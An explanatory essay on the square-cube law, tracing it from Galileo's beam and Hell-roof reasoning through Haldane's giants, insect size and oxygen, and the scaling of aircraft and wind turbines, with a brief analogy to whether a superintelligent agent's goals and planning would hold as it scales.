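# The Square-Cube Law and Scaling Arguments about Giants, Machines and Superintelligent Agents

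## What is the square-cube law, and why is it raised about superintelligence?

The square-cube law is the rule that when a shape grows by a factor k in every direction, its areas grow by k squared and its volume by k cubed. Weight is proportional to volume, while the strength of a rope, a bone or a pillar is proportional to the area of its cross-section. A large body therefore has more weight to carry for each unit of strength than a small body of the same shape and material, and at some size it collapses. Galileo Galilei worked this out for beams, ships and the bones of giants in *Dialogues Concerning Two New Sciences* (1638), and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane later wrote an essay on what it means for animals.

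People also use the law as an analogy in arguments about artificial intelligence. A storyteller can easily describe a man sixty feet tall, but such a man could not stand up. A mind far more intelligent than any human is just as easy to describe, but that does not show that it could work.

### Areas, volumes and strength

A cube with sides of one centimetre has faces of one square centimetre and a volume of one cubic centimetre. If the sides are ten centimetres long instead, each face covers 100 square centimetres and the volume is 1,000 cubic centimetres. If both cubes are made of the same material, the larger one weighs 1,000 times as much but rests on a base only 100 times as large, so each square centimetre of the base bears ten times the load. In general, making the sides k times as long multiplies the weight by k cubed and the area of the base by k squared, so the load on each unit of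 area grows by a factor of k.

Isometric scaling means changing the size of a thing while keeping its shape and materials the same, as with the cube. A scaling exponent is the power of length to which a quantity is proportional, which is 1 for lengths, 2 for areas and 3 for volumes. When a design depends on two quantities, the difference between their exponents determines how fast their ratio changes with size. The size at which the design fails also depends on how much spare strength it had to begin with. A structure that uses a fraction f of its strength to hold itself up reaches its limit when its lengths are multiplied by 1/f. This is its critical size, above which (or, for other designs, below which) it stops working.

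A rope's strength grows with its cross-sectional area because a thicker rope has more fibres to carry the load. The physicist Michael Fowler illustrates this in *Scaling* (2006) with a chandelier hanging from a rope just strong enough to hold it. Doubling every dimension of both makes the chandelier eight times as heavy. The rope's cross-section now contains four times as many fibres, so it can hold only four times the original weight, and it snaps. The rope's extra length does not affect its strength, provided that its own weight is small. One of the speakers in *Two New Sciences* objects that a long rope must be weaker than a short one. In reply, he is asked where the long rope will break. Wherever he puts the break, the fibres at that point bear the same pull whether the rope above them is one cubit long or forty.

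The mathematician Joel David Hamkins states in *Why Human Giants Defy the Laws of Physics* that if a structure already carrying its maximum load is enlarged tenfold in every dimension, it can carry only a tenth of the enlarged load. The larger structure is still a hundred times stronger in absolute terms, and people who say that big things are weak mean weak in proportion to their own weight.

The same arithmetic applies wherever an effect that depends on area opposes one that depends on volume. A stone with one tenth the radius of another has a thousandth of the weight but a hundredth of the surface, so water slows it far more in proportion to its weight. Fowler says this is why mud can take days to settle through a depth of water that a pebble of the same rock sinks through in a second or two.

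### The roof of Hell

Galileo got the answer wrong at first. As a young man with no degree and no post, he gave two lectures to the Florentine Academy on the shape, location and size of Hell in Dante's *Inferno*. *Comment on 'Galileo's discovery of scaling laws'* (2002), a note in the *American Journal of Physics*, dates the lectures to 1588, while the physicist Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond dates them to 1587 in *In Dante's Inferno* (2009). Two commentators had worked out rival plans of Hell from hints in the poem. Antonio Manetti, a Florentine, described a cone with its point at the centre of the earth and Jerusalem above the middle of its mouth, under a roof of rock one eighth of the earth's radius thick. Alessandro Vellutello, from the rival city of Lucca, proposed a Hell about a thousand times smaller in volume. Galileo sided with Manetti.

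Some readers had doubted that Manetti's roof could support itself. In *Galileo's Discovery of Scaling Laws* (2002), the physicist Mark Peterson quotes Galileo's answer, an example from building. A small vault spanning 30 braccia (a man stood about three braccia tall) is safe with a thickness of 4 braccia, and would stand with 1 or perhaps even ½. Manetti's roof was about 405 miles thick. Galileo subtracted 100 miles for the depth of the sea and for a cavern that Dante places near the top, and judged the remaining thickness far more than enough.

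At a scale of one braccio to a hundred miles, the two vaults closely match in proportions but not in strength. Peterson puts the enlargement at a factor of 100,000, so the stress in the rock (the force per unit area) would be 100,000 times that in the mason's vault, and the roof would collapse at once.

The slip is curious because Galileo knew that volumes can't be treated like areas. Earlier writers had thought Hell filled a sixth of the earth, which is its share of a flat cross-section. Lévy-Leblond recounts that Galileo corrected them in the same lectures, using methods from Archimedes to calculate that Hell filled a little less than a fourteenth of the earth's volume. He had not yet applied the distinction to the strength of rock.

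Nor would real buildings have warned him. Masons had copied proportions from small vaults to large ones for centuries, with good results, because stone is enormously strong for the loads that a building puts on it. The engineer Jacques Heyman, in *Why ancient cathedrals stand up*, cites nineteenth-century figures for how tall a plain column could be before it crushed its own base: 2 kilometres for a medium sandstone, 10 kilometres for granite. The stone vault of Beauvais, the tallest Gothic cathedral, is 48 metres up. At such sizes an arch stands or falls by its geometry. Its forces must run along a line that stays inside the stone, and a drawing of that line looks the same at any scale. The engineer Santiago Huerta (2006), in *Galileo was Wrong*, calculates where strength takes over. For a sandstone arch of ordinary proportions he gets a largest span of 128 metres at a cautious working stress,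 and 640 metres if the stone is on the point of crushing. A copied vault is fine below those spans, and Manetti's was thousands of miles across. (Huerta also faults the older Galileo for the reverse mistake: in 1638 he extended his limit to palaces and temples, where strength was not what held builders back.)

Galileo published the correction about fifty years after the lectures. *Two New Sciences* is a conversation among three men: Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, Sagredo, an intelligent Venetian, and Simplicio, who usually defends Aristotle. It opens with a discussion of the Arsenal, the state shipyard of Venice. Fowler reprints these pages in *Galileo on Scaling*. An old workman has told the friends that the yard puts heavier scaffolding and bracing around a big ship at its launch, because a big ship may split under its own weight and a small boat will not. Sagredo thinks this is folklore.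 He argues that mechanics rests on geometry, and that a large circle or triangle has the same properties as a small one, so a large machine with the same proportions as a sound small one should be just as sound.

Salviati tells him that he is wrong. Salviati argues that even a big machine made of perfect, unvarying matter would be proportionally weaker than a small one, because matter has weight and geometrical figures have none. Knots, flaws and other defects in the material therefore cannot fully explain why big machines fail. For any structure of given material and proportions there is "a necessary limit beyond which neither art nor nature can pass".

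Peterson argues that the roof of Hell led Galileo to this theory. This is an interpretation, since Galileo never mentioned the lectures in print, but the circumstantial evidence is suggestive. The theory is much older than the book. In a 1609 letter Galileo announced results on the strength of beams that, in the book, build on the scaling propositions, and he used a scaling argument in a 1612 work on floating bodies. He also seems to have wanted the lectures forgotten. In 1594 a man asked him for a copy and could not get one, and his first biographer, who lived in his house, apparently never heard of them. Peterson's explanation is that Florentine scholars made their names by attacking each other in public, and any friend of Vellutello's could have exposed the mistake. In the book, Salviati also admits he once believed that similar solids were similarly strong. Lévy-Leblond finds Peterson's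 argument persuasive.

*Galileo and the Challenge of the Arsenal* (Renn and Valleriani, 2001) gives a rival account that takes the shipyard scene literally. After the battle of Lepanto in 1571, the Venetian navy wanted larger galleys that could carry heavy guns, and in 1593 it asked its experts how to row them. Nicolò Balbi, one of the governors of the naval committee, warned that oars lengthened from 36 feet to 40 would snap under any small force, and that oars thick enough to survive would be too heavy for four men or even six. The foreman in charge of oars also called the longer ones fragile. That March, Giacomo Contarini, a commissioner of the Arsenal, consulted Galileo, who sent back an analysis of the oar as a lever with its blade almost fixed in the water. If the question is what breaks the oar rather than what moves the ship, this is very nearly the beam fixed in a wall on which Galileo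 built his theory.

The Arsenal papers show that Venetian shipwrights knew about the problem in 1593. They do not show that Galileo saw Balbi's warning, and Galileo's own letter is about propulsion, not breakage. Peterson's account better explains Galileo's silence about the lectures, though Salviati credits a more ordinary source, the observation that tall men are hurt more by falls than small children are. The two histories are compatible, because if Galileo had made a mistake about a vault in 1588, he would have quickly understood the significance of a fragile oar five years later.

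### A beam fixed in a wall

Galileo's central example is a rod that sticks out horizontally from a wall and supports only its own weight. That weight tends to turn the rod downward about the point where it enters the wall, and the material there resists. The two effects are easiest to compare in modern terms.

Let the beam have length L, depth h from top to bottom, and width b. Its density is ρ, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, which turns mass into weight. The beam's weight is ρgbhL. That weight is spread evenly along the length, so it acts as if it all sat at the midpoint, a distance L/2 from the wall. Weight times distance gives the turning effect at the wall:

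turning effect = ρgbhL × L/2 = ρgbhL²/2

Now for the resistance. As the beam sags, its upper half stretches and its lower half is under compression. The stress is greatest at the top and bottom edges and falls evenly to zero at mid-depth. Call the greatest stress s. The upper half has an area of bh/2 and an average stress of s/2, so it pulls with a force of sbh/4, and the lower half pushes back with an equal force. The two forces act along lines 2h/3 apart. Force times separation gives the resistance:

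resistance = sbh/4 × 2h/3 = sbh²/6

While the beam holds, the two effects are equal. Setting them equal and solving for s gives

peak stress = 3 × ρ × g × L² / h

The width cancels out because two identical planks side by side are no better at holding themselves up than one. If every dimension of the beam is multiplied by k, L² grows by a factor of k² and h by a factor of k, so the peak stress grows by a factor of k, and a beam twice the size has twice the peak stress.

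Strictly, the exponents here are 4 and 3. The turning effect of the weight grows as k to the fourth power, because the weight grows as k cubed and acts on an arm that is k times longer. The resistance grows as k cubed, since it combines an area (k squared) with a depth (k). The turning effect therefore outgrows the resistance by a factor of k, just as weight outgrew area for the cube on its base.

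Suppose a wooden beam is 4 metres long and 10 centimetres deep, with a density of 600 kilograms per cubic metre. The formula gives a peak stress of about 2.8 million pascals (newtons per square metre). If the wood breaks at 56 million pascals, the beam is at 5% of its breaking point and looks very safe. The critical enlargement is 1/0.05, or 20.

| Enlargement | Length | Depth | Weight, compared with the original | Peak stress, as share of breaking stress | Load the free end can hold, in multiples of the beam's own weight |
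|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 m | 0.1 m | 1 | 5% | 9.5 |
| 2 | 8 m | 0.2 m | 8 | 10% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 20 m | 0.5 m | 125 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 40 m | 1 m | 1,000 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 80 m | 2 m | 8,000 | 100% | 0 |

The last column uses a rule from Galileo's first proposition. A load at the free end has twice the leverage of the same weight spread along the beam, so a two-pound beam with ten pounds at its tip behaves like a weightless beam with eleven pounds there. As the beam in the table is scaled up, its spare capacity shrinks relative to its weight well before it collapses. At ten times its original size, it still stands and can hold about fifty times the original load, but that load is only half the beam's own weight.

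Galileo proved that there is exactly one such limit for each shape. Among similar beams of one material, every beam larger than the limit breaks under its own weight, and every smaller one can carry something extra. He also showed that to keep the stress the same, the depth has to grow as the square of the length, so a beam twice as long must be four times as deep. Our 80-metre beam would have to be 40 metres deep, half its length, to be as safe as the original. Galileo's well-known drawing of a giant's swollen bone illustrates the same point about animals.

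Galileo's one mistake was to imagine the beam turning on its lower edge as if on a hinge, with the fibres across the whole section pulling against the load. He overlooked the compression in the lower part. His formula for the resistance is in effect sbh²/2, three times the modern value. Edme Mariotte pointed toward the correct account in the 1680s, Antoine Parent gave the first correct analysis in 1713, and Huerta notes that some handbooks still repeated the error after 1800. The formula would have been dangerous for sizing an actual beam, but it contains the same powers of width and depth as the modern one, so the constant cancels in any comparison between beams of the same shape. Galileo would have put the critical size three times too high, but he was right that a critical size exists and that stress rises in proportion to size.

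A beam's breaking strength is proportional to its cross-sectional area times its depth, as Huerta says, and hence to the cube of its diameter. A footnote of Peterson's could mislead here, because it gives the fourth power of the diameter as the correct modern rule. The fourth power applies to stiffness, which determines how far a beam bends under a given load.

The result applies only to structures that mainly carry their own weight, fail by breaking, and keep the same material and proportions as they grow. A different material or shape changes the critical size. Masonry arches can be scaled up a long way before this limit applies, because breaking is not their main risk.

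### From large bodies to capable machines

A superintelligent agent is a hypothetical system that chooses actions to pursue goals and far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. People who describe such agents often assume they also have stable goals and plan coherently. Having stable goals means that the agent keeps pursuing the same goals as it runs, learns and becomes more capable. Planning coherently means that its actions fit together over a long project, with later steps building on earlier ones rather than undoing them.

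People have both properties to a modest degree. Some keep to a purpose for decades, and most can carry out a plan with a few dozen steps. People imagine a superintelligent agent by taking a mind like their own, increasing its ability, and leaving the relations among its parts unchanged. This is isometric scaling, which is also how Sagredo reasoned about ships.

The resemblance proves nothing yet, and loose arguments about size are easy to make. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), released on April Fools' Day, gives seven arguments that no machine can ever be larger than a human being. One is that engineers will never build anything bigger than a person because biologists cannot fully explain how people grow. Another is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it might refer to height, weight or volume. A third is that a machine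 and a human together will always be larger than the machine alone. The paper parodies stock objections to machine superintelligence by replacing intelligence with size, and the parody works because things larger than people, such as lamp posts, plainly exist. Unlike Galileo's argument, none of the seven compares how fast two quantities grow and identifies the size at which one overtakes the other. An argument that superintelligent agents are impossible merely because giants are would have the same flaw.

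The joke about "human-level largeness" does have a serious side, because the size of an AI system can be measured in several ways, whereas a single length describes the size of a beam that keeps its proportions. One measure is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that are set during training and store what the system has learned. Another is the training computation, the total arithmetic used to set them. A third is the computation used to produce an answer, which grows when a system works through a problem at length before replying. These measures vary separately, since one trained model can spend a second on a question or an hour. None of them is the same as ability, because better data or training methods can make a system more capable without changing its size. A trend measured against one kind of scale may not hold for another.

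Once it is clear which scale is growing, evidence could test the comparison with beams. Stable goals and coherent planning may fail as systems grow, as the beam does, if whatever disrupts them, such as the number of places where a plan can go wrong, increases faster than whatever holds them together. Or they may appear only as systems grow. A small system might choose so erratically that it has no goal to keep, while a larger one might settle into a consistent pattern. The critical size would then be a minimum. These properties may also not depend on size at all, just as a triangle's angles stay the same when it is enlarged.

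## Why can there be no sixty-foot man and no mammal the size of an insect?

A beam only has to hold itself up, but an animal also has to breathe, eat, pump blood and keep warm, and a change of size disrupts each of these differently. J. B. S. Haldane discussed them in "On Being the Right Size", a 1926 essay that he reprinted in *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* (1927). The essay is mostly about animals, though it goes on to aeroplanes and forms of government.

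### The giant's thigh bone

Haldane's first example is the giants Pope and Pagan, who were sixty feet tall in the pictures of a *Pilgrim's Progress* he had owned as a child. They are ten times as tall, wide and thick as Christian, the book's hero, so each weighs a thousand times as much as he does, or 80 to 90 tons. The cross-sections of their bones are only a hundred times as large, so every square inch of bone carries ten times the load. Haldane says that a human thigh bone breaks under about ten times a man's weight, so the giants would have broken a thigh at every step. He supposed that this was why the picture showed them sitting down.

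On these numbers, a man standing on one leg uses a tenth of the strength of his thigh bone, so the critical enlargement is ten, and the bone breaks at a height of sixty feet. The real limit is probably lower, because running puts much more than the body's weight on a leg, and the muscles that keep a bent leg from folding also compress the bone. The biologist Andrew Biewener compared mammals of many sizes during hard running and jumping, and found peak bone stresses of between a quarter and a half of the breaking stress. If a man has a similar margin, and his enlarged copy moves in the same way, the height at which the copy would break its legs in a sprint is somewhere between twelve and twenty-four feet.

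The giant's heart would also struggle to get blood to his head. Haldane notes that tall animals have to pump their blood higher, which takes more pressure and tougher vessels. A man's head is about 45 centimetres above his heart, and raising blood that far takes a pressure of about 35 millimetres of mercury. The giant's head would be 4.5 metres above his heart, so raising the blood would take about 350 millimetres, nearly three times the peak pressure in a healthy man's arteries. The giant would need still more pressure to push the blood through his brain.

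### Galileo's drawing

Galileo considered how to make a giant's skeleton strong enough. In the second day of *Two New Sciences*, Salviati presents a sketch of two bones, one of ordinary size and the other three times as long. He has thickened the longer bone enough to serve a correspondingly large animal as well as the small bone serves a small one.

An animal three times as tall, with the same build, weighs 27 times as much. If the bone works as a pillar, it needs 27 times the cross-sectional area to keep the stress the same. Area grows as the square of thickness, so the bone must be √27, or about 5.2, times as thick, whereas in an exact scaled-up copy it would be only three times as thick.

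The bone Galileo drew is thicker still, roughly nine times as thick as the original. That is more than a pillar needs, but it matches what he had just proved for a beam sticking out of a wall, whose depth must grow as the square of its length. The results differ because the pillar carries a body of fixed weight, while the beam carries only itself, so making it thicker also increases its load.

Galileo does not explain how he chose the proportions, and he may have had a real object in mind. *Galileo Among the Giants* (2023) points out that the drawing resembles a supposed giant's bone found in the south of France about twenty years earlier. Members of the Academy of the Lynx, a scientific society that Galileo corresponded with, were discussing such finds in the 1620s and 1630s.

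Thickening the bones helps only up to a point, because bone is heavy. A bone three times as long and 5.2 times as thick weighs 81 times as much as the original, in a body that should weigh only 27 times as much, so the skeleton's share of the body triples. By the same calculation, Haldane's giant would have bones 32 times as thick as a man's and a skeleton 10,000 times as heavy. Since a man's skeleton is about 15% of his weight, the giant's skeleton alone would weigh 1.5 times as much as the whole giant was supposed to. Galileo saw that a giant would have to be made of harder material, have a monstrous shape, or be weaker for his size than ordinary men.

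### Keeping warm

If a man shrank to a tenth of his height, his bones would have a hundredth of their former strength but carry only a thousandth of the weight, so they would support him easily. Hamkins says that the six-inch Lilliputians of *Gulliver's Travels* could carry huge loads for their size. Galileo guessed that a small dog could carry two or three dogs of its own size, while a horse could not carry even one other horse.

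A Lilliputian would have trouble keeping warm. A warm-blooded animal produces heat throughout its volume and loses it through its surface. If the animal is shrunk to 1/k of its length, each gram of flesh has k times as much skin to lose heat through. To stay at the same temperature, the animal must produce k times as much heat per gram, so it must eat k times as much in proportion to its weight.

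Haldane illustrates this with mice. Five thousand mice weigh as much as a man, but together they have about seventeen times his surface area and eat about seventeen times as much. The cube root of 5,000 is about seventeen, so a mouse with a man's proportions would be about a seventeenth of his length. A mouse eats about a quarter of its weight each day, mainly to keep warm.

Real small mammals need somewhat less food than this argument predicts. The physiologist Max Kleiber found in 1932 that the heat mammals produce at rest grows roughly as the three-quarter power of their weight, not the two-thirds power that surface area implies. By his rule, the 5,000 mice would eat about eight times as much as the man. The table starts with Haldane's mouse and applies both rules to smaller and smaller mammals.

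| Length, compared with a mouse | Weight | Daily food if it follows surface area | Daily food on Kleiber's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 g | 25% of body weight | 25% of body weight |
| 1/2 | 2 g | 50% | 42% |
| 1/5 | 0.13 g | 125% | 84% |
| 1/10 | 0.016 g | 250% | 141% |

The second row of the table covers the smallest living mammals, the Etruscan shrew at about 1.8 grams and Kitti's hog-nosed bat, from Thailand and Myanmar, at about 2 grams. The largest beetles are many times heavier than either. The shrew's actual food intake is higher than the table's figure, and it often eats more than its own weight in a day. The bottom row is for a mammal roughly the weight of a housefly, which would need to find, digest and burn between one and a half and two and a half times its weight in food every day.

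An exact copy would fare worse than either column suggests, because its fur would be thinner too. Fur half as thick lets through twice as much heat per square centimetre. If fur provides most of the insulation, a copy a tenth as long loses heat a hundred times as fast per gram, rather than ten times.

The smaller a mammal is, the more food it needs relative to its weight to stay warm. This sets no fixed minimum size, unlike the limit at which a giant's thigh bone breaks, because the smallest possible mammal depends on how fast an animal can eat and how cold its surroundings are. Haldane overstated the point when he wrote that the Arctic has no small mammals. Spitsbergen, his example, had none smaller than the fox, but lemmings weighing tens of grams survive the winter in other parts of the high Arctic by living under the snow, where it is much warmer than in the air above.

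Eyes also limit how small a person could be. The light-sensitive cells in a human eye, the rods and cones, are little wider than a wavelength of light, and Haldane points out that making them smaller would not sharpen the image. A small eye therefore has room for fewer of them. A man a tenth of his normal height, with eyes in proportion, would have a hundredth as many and would see correspondingly less detail. Small animals partly make up for this with eyes that are large for their bodies, while a whale can manage with eyes little bigger than ours.

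### Falling, getting wet and jumping

A falling body stops speeding up when air drag equals its weight. Drag grows with the body's area and with the square of its speed, while weight grows with volume, so the final speed grows as the square root of length. A man's final speed is about 55 metres a second. A mouse a seventeenth of his length would reach about 13, and each gram of it would hit the ground with a seventeenth of the energy. Haldane claims that a mouse dropped down a thousand-yard mine shaft gets a slight shock and walks away, whereas a rat would probably die, a man certainly would, and a horse "splashes". Galileo, in the pages that Fowler reprints, says that a grasshopper can fall from a tower unharmed and an ant from the distance of the moon. He was right about the tower, but the ant would burn up in the atmosphere.

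Air resistance hardly matters in a short fall. Someone who topples over falls roughly his own height, so the energy of the fall is about his weight times his height, which together grow as the fourth power of height. A child half as tall as an adult therefore lands with a sixteenth of the energy, or half as much per gram. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *Natural History*, puts the child's energy at 1/32 of the adult's. He uses a fifth-power rule, which would be correct if speed grew in proportion to height, but in a fall speed grows only as the square root of height.

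For very small animals, water is a greater danger than falling. Haldane estimates that a man coming out of a bath carries about a pound of water, in a film a fiftieth of an inch thick. He says a wet mouse carries about its own weight in water, and a wet fly many times its own weight. Smaller animals do carry more water relative to their weight, but a film as thick as the man's would weigh only about a tenth as much as the mouse and about as much as the fly. Water trapped in the mouse's fur may account for some of the difference.

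Surface tension, the pull of a water surface along its edge, matters even more. It acts along a line, so it grows only in proportion to length, and in a body a tenth as long it is a hundred times as strong relative to weight. This is why some insects can walk on a pond, and why a fly that breaks through the surface may be unable to pull itself out. As Peterson recounts, Galileo made a similar comparison in 1612, when he remarked that cutting a thin floating plate into smaller squares would reduce each piece's weight faster than its edge. He offered this only as a hypothetical, because he had a different theory of why such plates float.

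How high an animal can jump depends much less on its size. The energy needed to reach a given height is proportional to the animal's weight, and the energy its muscles can supply is proportional to the weight of the muscles. If muscle is the same share of the body, both energies grow at the same rate and the height of the jump stays the same. So a flea as large as a man could not jump a thousand feet, though people often say it could. Haldane puts the flea's jump at two feet and the man's at five, and thinks insect muscle is somewhat less efficient than ours.

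### Why insects stay small

A large body also needs enough surface to absorb food and oxygen. Haldane begins with a microscopic worm, which absorbs oxygen through smooth skin and food through a straight gut. If the worm became ten times as long and kept its shape, it would need a thousand times as much of both for its muscles to work as well as before. Its skin and gut would have only a hundred times the area, so each square millimetre would have to absorb ten times as much. Beyond some size, the worm would need a body with more absorbing surface. Gills provide this as skin drawn out into tufts, and lungs as skin pushed inward. A man has about a hundred square yards of lung, and his gut is long and coiled, with a velvety surface. Haldane says of the higher animals: "They are more complicated because they are larger." A tapeworm has no such organs and gets enough surface by being flat. Gould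 notes that it may be twenty feet long but cannot be more than a fraction of an inch thick.

Insects instead take in air through holes in their sides. These open into tubes called tracheae, which branch until they reach the tissues as tracheoles. The review *Predicting Performance and Plasticity in the Development of Respiratory Structures* reports that tracheoles are usually between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Oxygen travels down the finest tubes by diffusion, the random movement of molecules, which is fast only over tiny distances. Haldane reckoned that any tissue deeper than a quarter of an inch would never get enough oxygen, and that this was why few insects are much thicker than half an inch.

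A tube that supplies tissue twice as deep must deliver twice as much oxygen over twice the distance. Doubling the distance halves the rate at which oxygen diffuses through a tube of given width, so by this arithmetic the tubes must take up four times as large a share of the body's cross-section. Gould concluded that even an insect the size of a small mammal would be "all invagination", with no room for other organs.

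Fossils seemed to confirm the theory. About 300 million years ago, in the Carboniferous period, dragonfly-like insects called griffinflies had wingspans of up to 70 centimetres. The widest living insects, some butterflies and moths, reach about 30 centimetres, according to Than (2012). Nautilus' *What Happened to the Ancient Bug Giants of 300 Million Years Ago* puts oxygen at about 30% of the air then, against 21% now. Experiments also seemed to support the theory. Duke University's *Insect Sizes & Oxygen* reports that insects reared in low oxygen grow much smaller than normal.

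The predicted effect is too small, which is a problem for the simplest version of this theory. By the same arithmetic, if the tubes take up the same share of the body, the depth that diffusion can supply grows only as the square root of the oxygen concentration. Going from 21% to 30% oxygen would therefore add about a fifth to an insect's length, but griffinflies had more than twice the wingspan of any living insect.

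Edward Snelling of the University of Pretoria and eleven colleagues reported a more direct test in *Nature* in 2026. They reasoned that if oxygen supply limited size, the breathing tubes called tracheoles should fill a much larger share of the muscle in large insects than in small ones. They looked at flight muscle, which uses oxygen very fast. Wits University's *The Breathing Myth That Misled Insect Biology* describes the sample as more than 1,300 microscope images from 44 species, covering a more than 10,000-fold range of body weight. Over that range the tracheoles' share of the muscle rose only slightly, and it is estimated at only about 1% even for the griffinflies. Blood capillaries take up as much as 10% of the flight or heart muscle of birds and mammals, so insects apparently have plenty of room for more tubes.

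This is strong evidence against a bottleneck in the muscle itself, but air has to reach the muscle first. *Isometric spiracular scaling in scarab beetles* (2022) found that diffusion through beetles' breathing holes becomes inadequate as beetles grow. A beetle a hundred times heavier needs ten times the oxygen difference across the holes to drive diffusion. Large beetles get around this by pumping air through the holes, so the holes do not limit their size. The study did not measure the tubes between the holes and the muscle. Haldane knew that insects' breathing movements renew the air in the outer tubes, but he seems to have underestimated how much pumping can do.

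Oxygen might also have mattered before adulthood. *Can Oxygen Set Thermal Limits in an Insect and Drive Gigantism?* (2011) suggests that young insects living in water, where oxygen is scarcer than in air, may run short of it before adults do. Measurements of adult flight muscle cannot settle whether this happens. Gizmodo's *Study Challenges Popular Theory on Why Primordial Bugs Were So Darn Huge* reports that Snelling's team accepts that the oxygen theory is not "dead yet" but advises looking elsewhere for the cause of gigantism.

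University of Greifswald's *Atmospheric Oxygen Not Decisive for the Body Size of Insects* names predators and the mechanics of the external skeleton as the most probable alternative limits on insect size. Griffinflies had no birds to avoid, and Than reports a 2012 study, co-authored by Matthew Clapham, that attributes the absence of giant insects today to birds. The square-cube law matters for the skeleton because an insect grows by shedding its hard outer layer and making a larger one, and its body is soft in between. Gould argues that a large land animal would collapse during this stage, while lobsters and crabs can grow bigger because water supports them. A man-sized insect therefore still looks impossible, though lack of oxygen is probably not the reason.

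### Thicker legs and straighter legs

Large land animals exist because they are not enlarged copies of small ones. Haldane says a gazelle could grow large without breaking its bones if its legs became short and thick, like a rhinoceros's, or if its body became compact and its legs long and slanting, like a giraffe's. *The evolutionary biomechanics of locomotor function in giant land animals*, a 2021 review, finds that larger animals tend to have shorter, thicker limb bones, and that giants have the most extreme ones.

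No single formula describes how bones thicken as animals get larger. The engineer Thomas McMahon proposed that thickness grows as length to the power 1.5, which would keep bones equally resistant to bending under the body's weight. According to *Where Have All the Giants Gone?*, a 2017 article on how animals cope with size, this fits hoofed mammals well, but across mammals of all sizes, bones come closer to keeping the same proportions. *Three-Dimensional Geometric Analysis of Felid Limb Bone Allometry*, a 2009 study of cat skeletons, cites evidence that small mammals keep their proportions more closely than large ones do. In the cats, the exponent varied between bones and even along the same bone.

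Thicker bones alone don't offset the extra weight of larger mammals. The 2017 article cites Biewener's calculation that, even with slightly thicker bones, peak stress would rise as body weight to the power 0.28. A thousandfold increase in weight would then raise stress about sevenfold, compared with tenfold for an exact scaled-up copy. Yet Biewener found that peak stresses were about the same in running animals from small rodents to horses.

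Posture accounts for most of the difference. A mouse runs in a crouch, and a horse runs with its legs much straighter. When a foot presses on the ground, the ground pushes back. If the knee is sharply bent, this push acts at some distance from the joint and tends to fold the leg. The muscles that resist it are attached close to the joint, so they have poor leverage and must pull several times as hard as the ground pushes. Most of the load on the bone comes from that pull. In a straighter leg the push passes nearer the joint, so the muscles don't have to pull as hard. Biewener found that the muscles' leverage improves roughly as body weight to the power 0.26, so an animal a thousand times as heavy needs only about a sixth as much muscle force per unit of weight. This almost cancels the sevenfold rise in stress.

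Straight legs make an animal slower to accelerate and turn, and there is a limit to how straight they can be. An elephant's legs are already close to columns. Straightening his legs would not save Haldane's giant either, because people already walk with theirs nearly straight.

Gould once overheard a girl in a New York playground ask whether a dog could be as large as an elephant. Her friend said no, because a dog that big would look like an elephant. The scaling argument establishes little more than the friend's point, that an animal of a very different size would need a different design. It rules out a sixty-foot man with a man's proportions, bones and posture, and a fly-sized mammal that keeps a mammal's temperature on a mammal's diet. It does not set one maximum size for all animals, because the critical size depends on the design.

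In *Two New Sciences*, Simplicio offers whales as a counterexample, since he has heard that they are ten times as large as elephants. Salviati answers that a huge body needs either stronger bones or less weight on them. Water reduces the load on a whale's bones by holding up both the flesh and the bones, and Sagredo adds that a whale pulled ashore would eventually be crushed under its own mass. On land, the largest sauropod dinosaurs came close to the weight of Haldane's giant, but they spread it over four thick, upright legs.

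## Which machines fail when enlarged, and which work only when large?

Aircraft become harder to build as they grow, because a bigger aeroplane has to move faster to stay up. Air supports an aeroplane only while it moves, unlike water, which can hold up a whale that lies still. Steamships and nuclear reactors, by contrast, need a certain size before they work at all, again because volumes grow faster than surfaces.

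### Wings and minimum speed

A wing's lift depends on its area S, its speed v and the density of the air ρ:

lift = ½ × ρ × v² × S × C

C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and on how steeply it meets the air. It has a maximum, because a wing that tilts too far stalls and loses most of its lift. In level flight the lift equals the weight W, so with C at its maximum

minimum speed = √(2W / (ρ × S × C))

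If an aircraft is copied with every length multiplied by k, its weight grows as k cubed and its wing area as k squared. Each square metre of wing then carries k times the weight, so the minimum flying speed grows as the square root of k.

A light aeroplane that weighs 1,000 kilograms and has 16 square metres of wing carries about 63 kilograms on each square metre. If its maximum lift coefficient is 1.6, it can fly as slowly as 25 metres a second. A copy four times as large in every dimension weighs 64 tonnes, carries 250 kilograms on each square metre, and cannot fly slower than 50 metres a second.

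The power needed grows faster than the weight, as k to the power 3.5, because power is thrust times speed and thrust is a fixed fraction of the weight for a given shape. In Haldane's example, which uses the same fourfold enlargement, the larger machine weighs 64 times as much and needs 128 times the horsepower. He also applied the rule to angels, calculating that one with muscles no better than a pigeon's would need a breast projecting about four feet to hold them. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued against passenger-carrying aircraft on the grounds that weight grows faster than wing area.

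An aeroplane approaches this limit slowly as it is enlarged, though, because the power needed per kilogram grows only as the square root of k. Suppose the engine makes up a tenth of a light aeroplane's weight and is only just powerful enough. In an enlarged copy with the same type of engine, the engine would have to account for all the weight at k = 100. The giant's thigh bone, which also starts at a tenth of its limit, breaks at k = 10.

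The wings would break first. The lift on them grows as k cubed, like the weight of Galileo's beam, so the stress where they join the body grows in proportion to k.

Airliners avoid these limits by differing from light aeroplanes in more than size. A short-haul airliner carries about 600 kilograms on each square metre of wing, ten times as much as the light aeroplane, and lands at around 250 kilometres an hour on a long concrete runway. Flaps that slide out of the wing for landing increase both S and C. Jet engines give far more power per kilogram than piston engines. Fuel tanks inside the wings put some of the weight where the lift is, which reduces the bending.

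### Wind turbines

A wind turbine draws power from the wind passing through the circle its blades sweep, so its power grows as the square of the rotor's diameter. The mass of the blades grows as the cube if they keep their shape. Sieros, Chaviaropoulos and colleagues (2012), in *Upscaling Wind Turbines*, applied these rules to a 5-megawatt turbine with a rotor 126 metres across. Doubling the diameter to 252 metres gives 20 megawatts, four times the power, but makes the blades eight times as heavy, so the blade mass per megawatt doubles.

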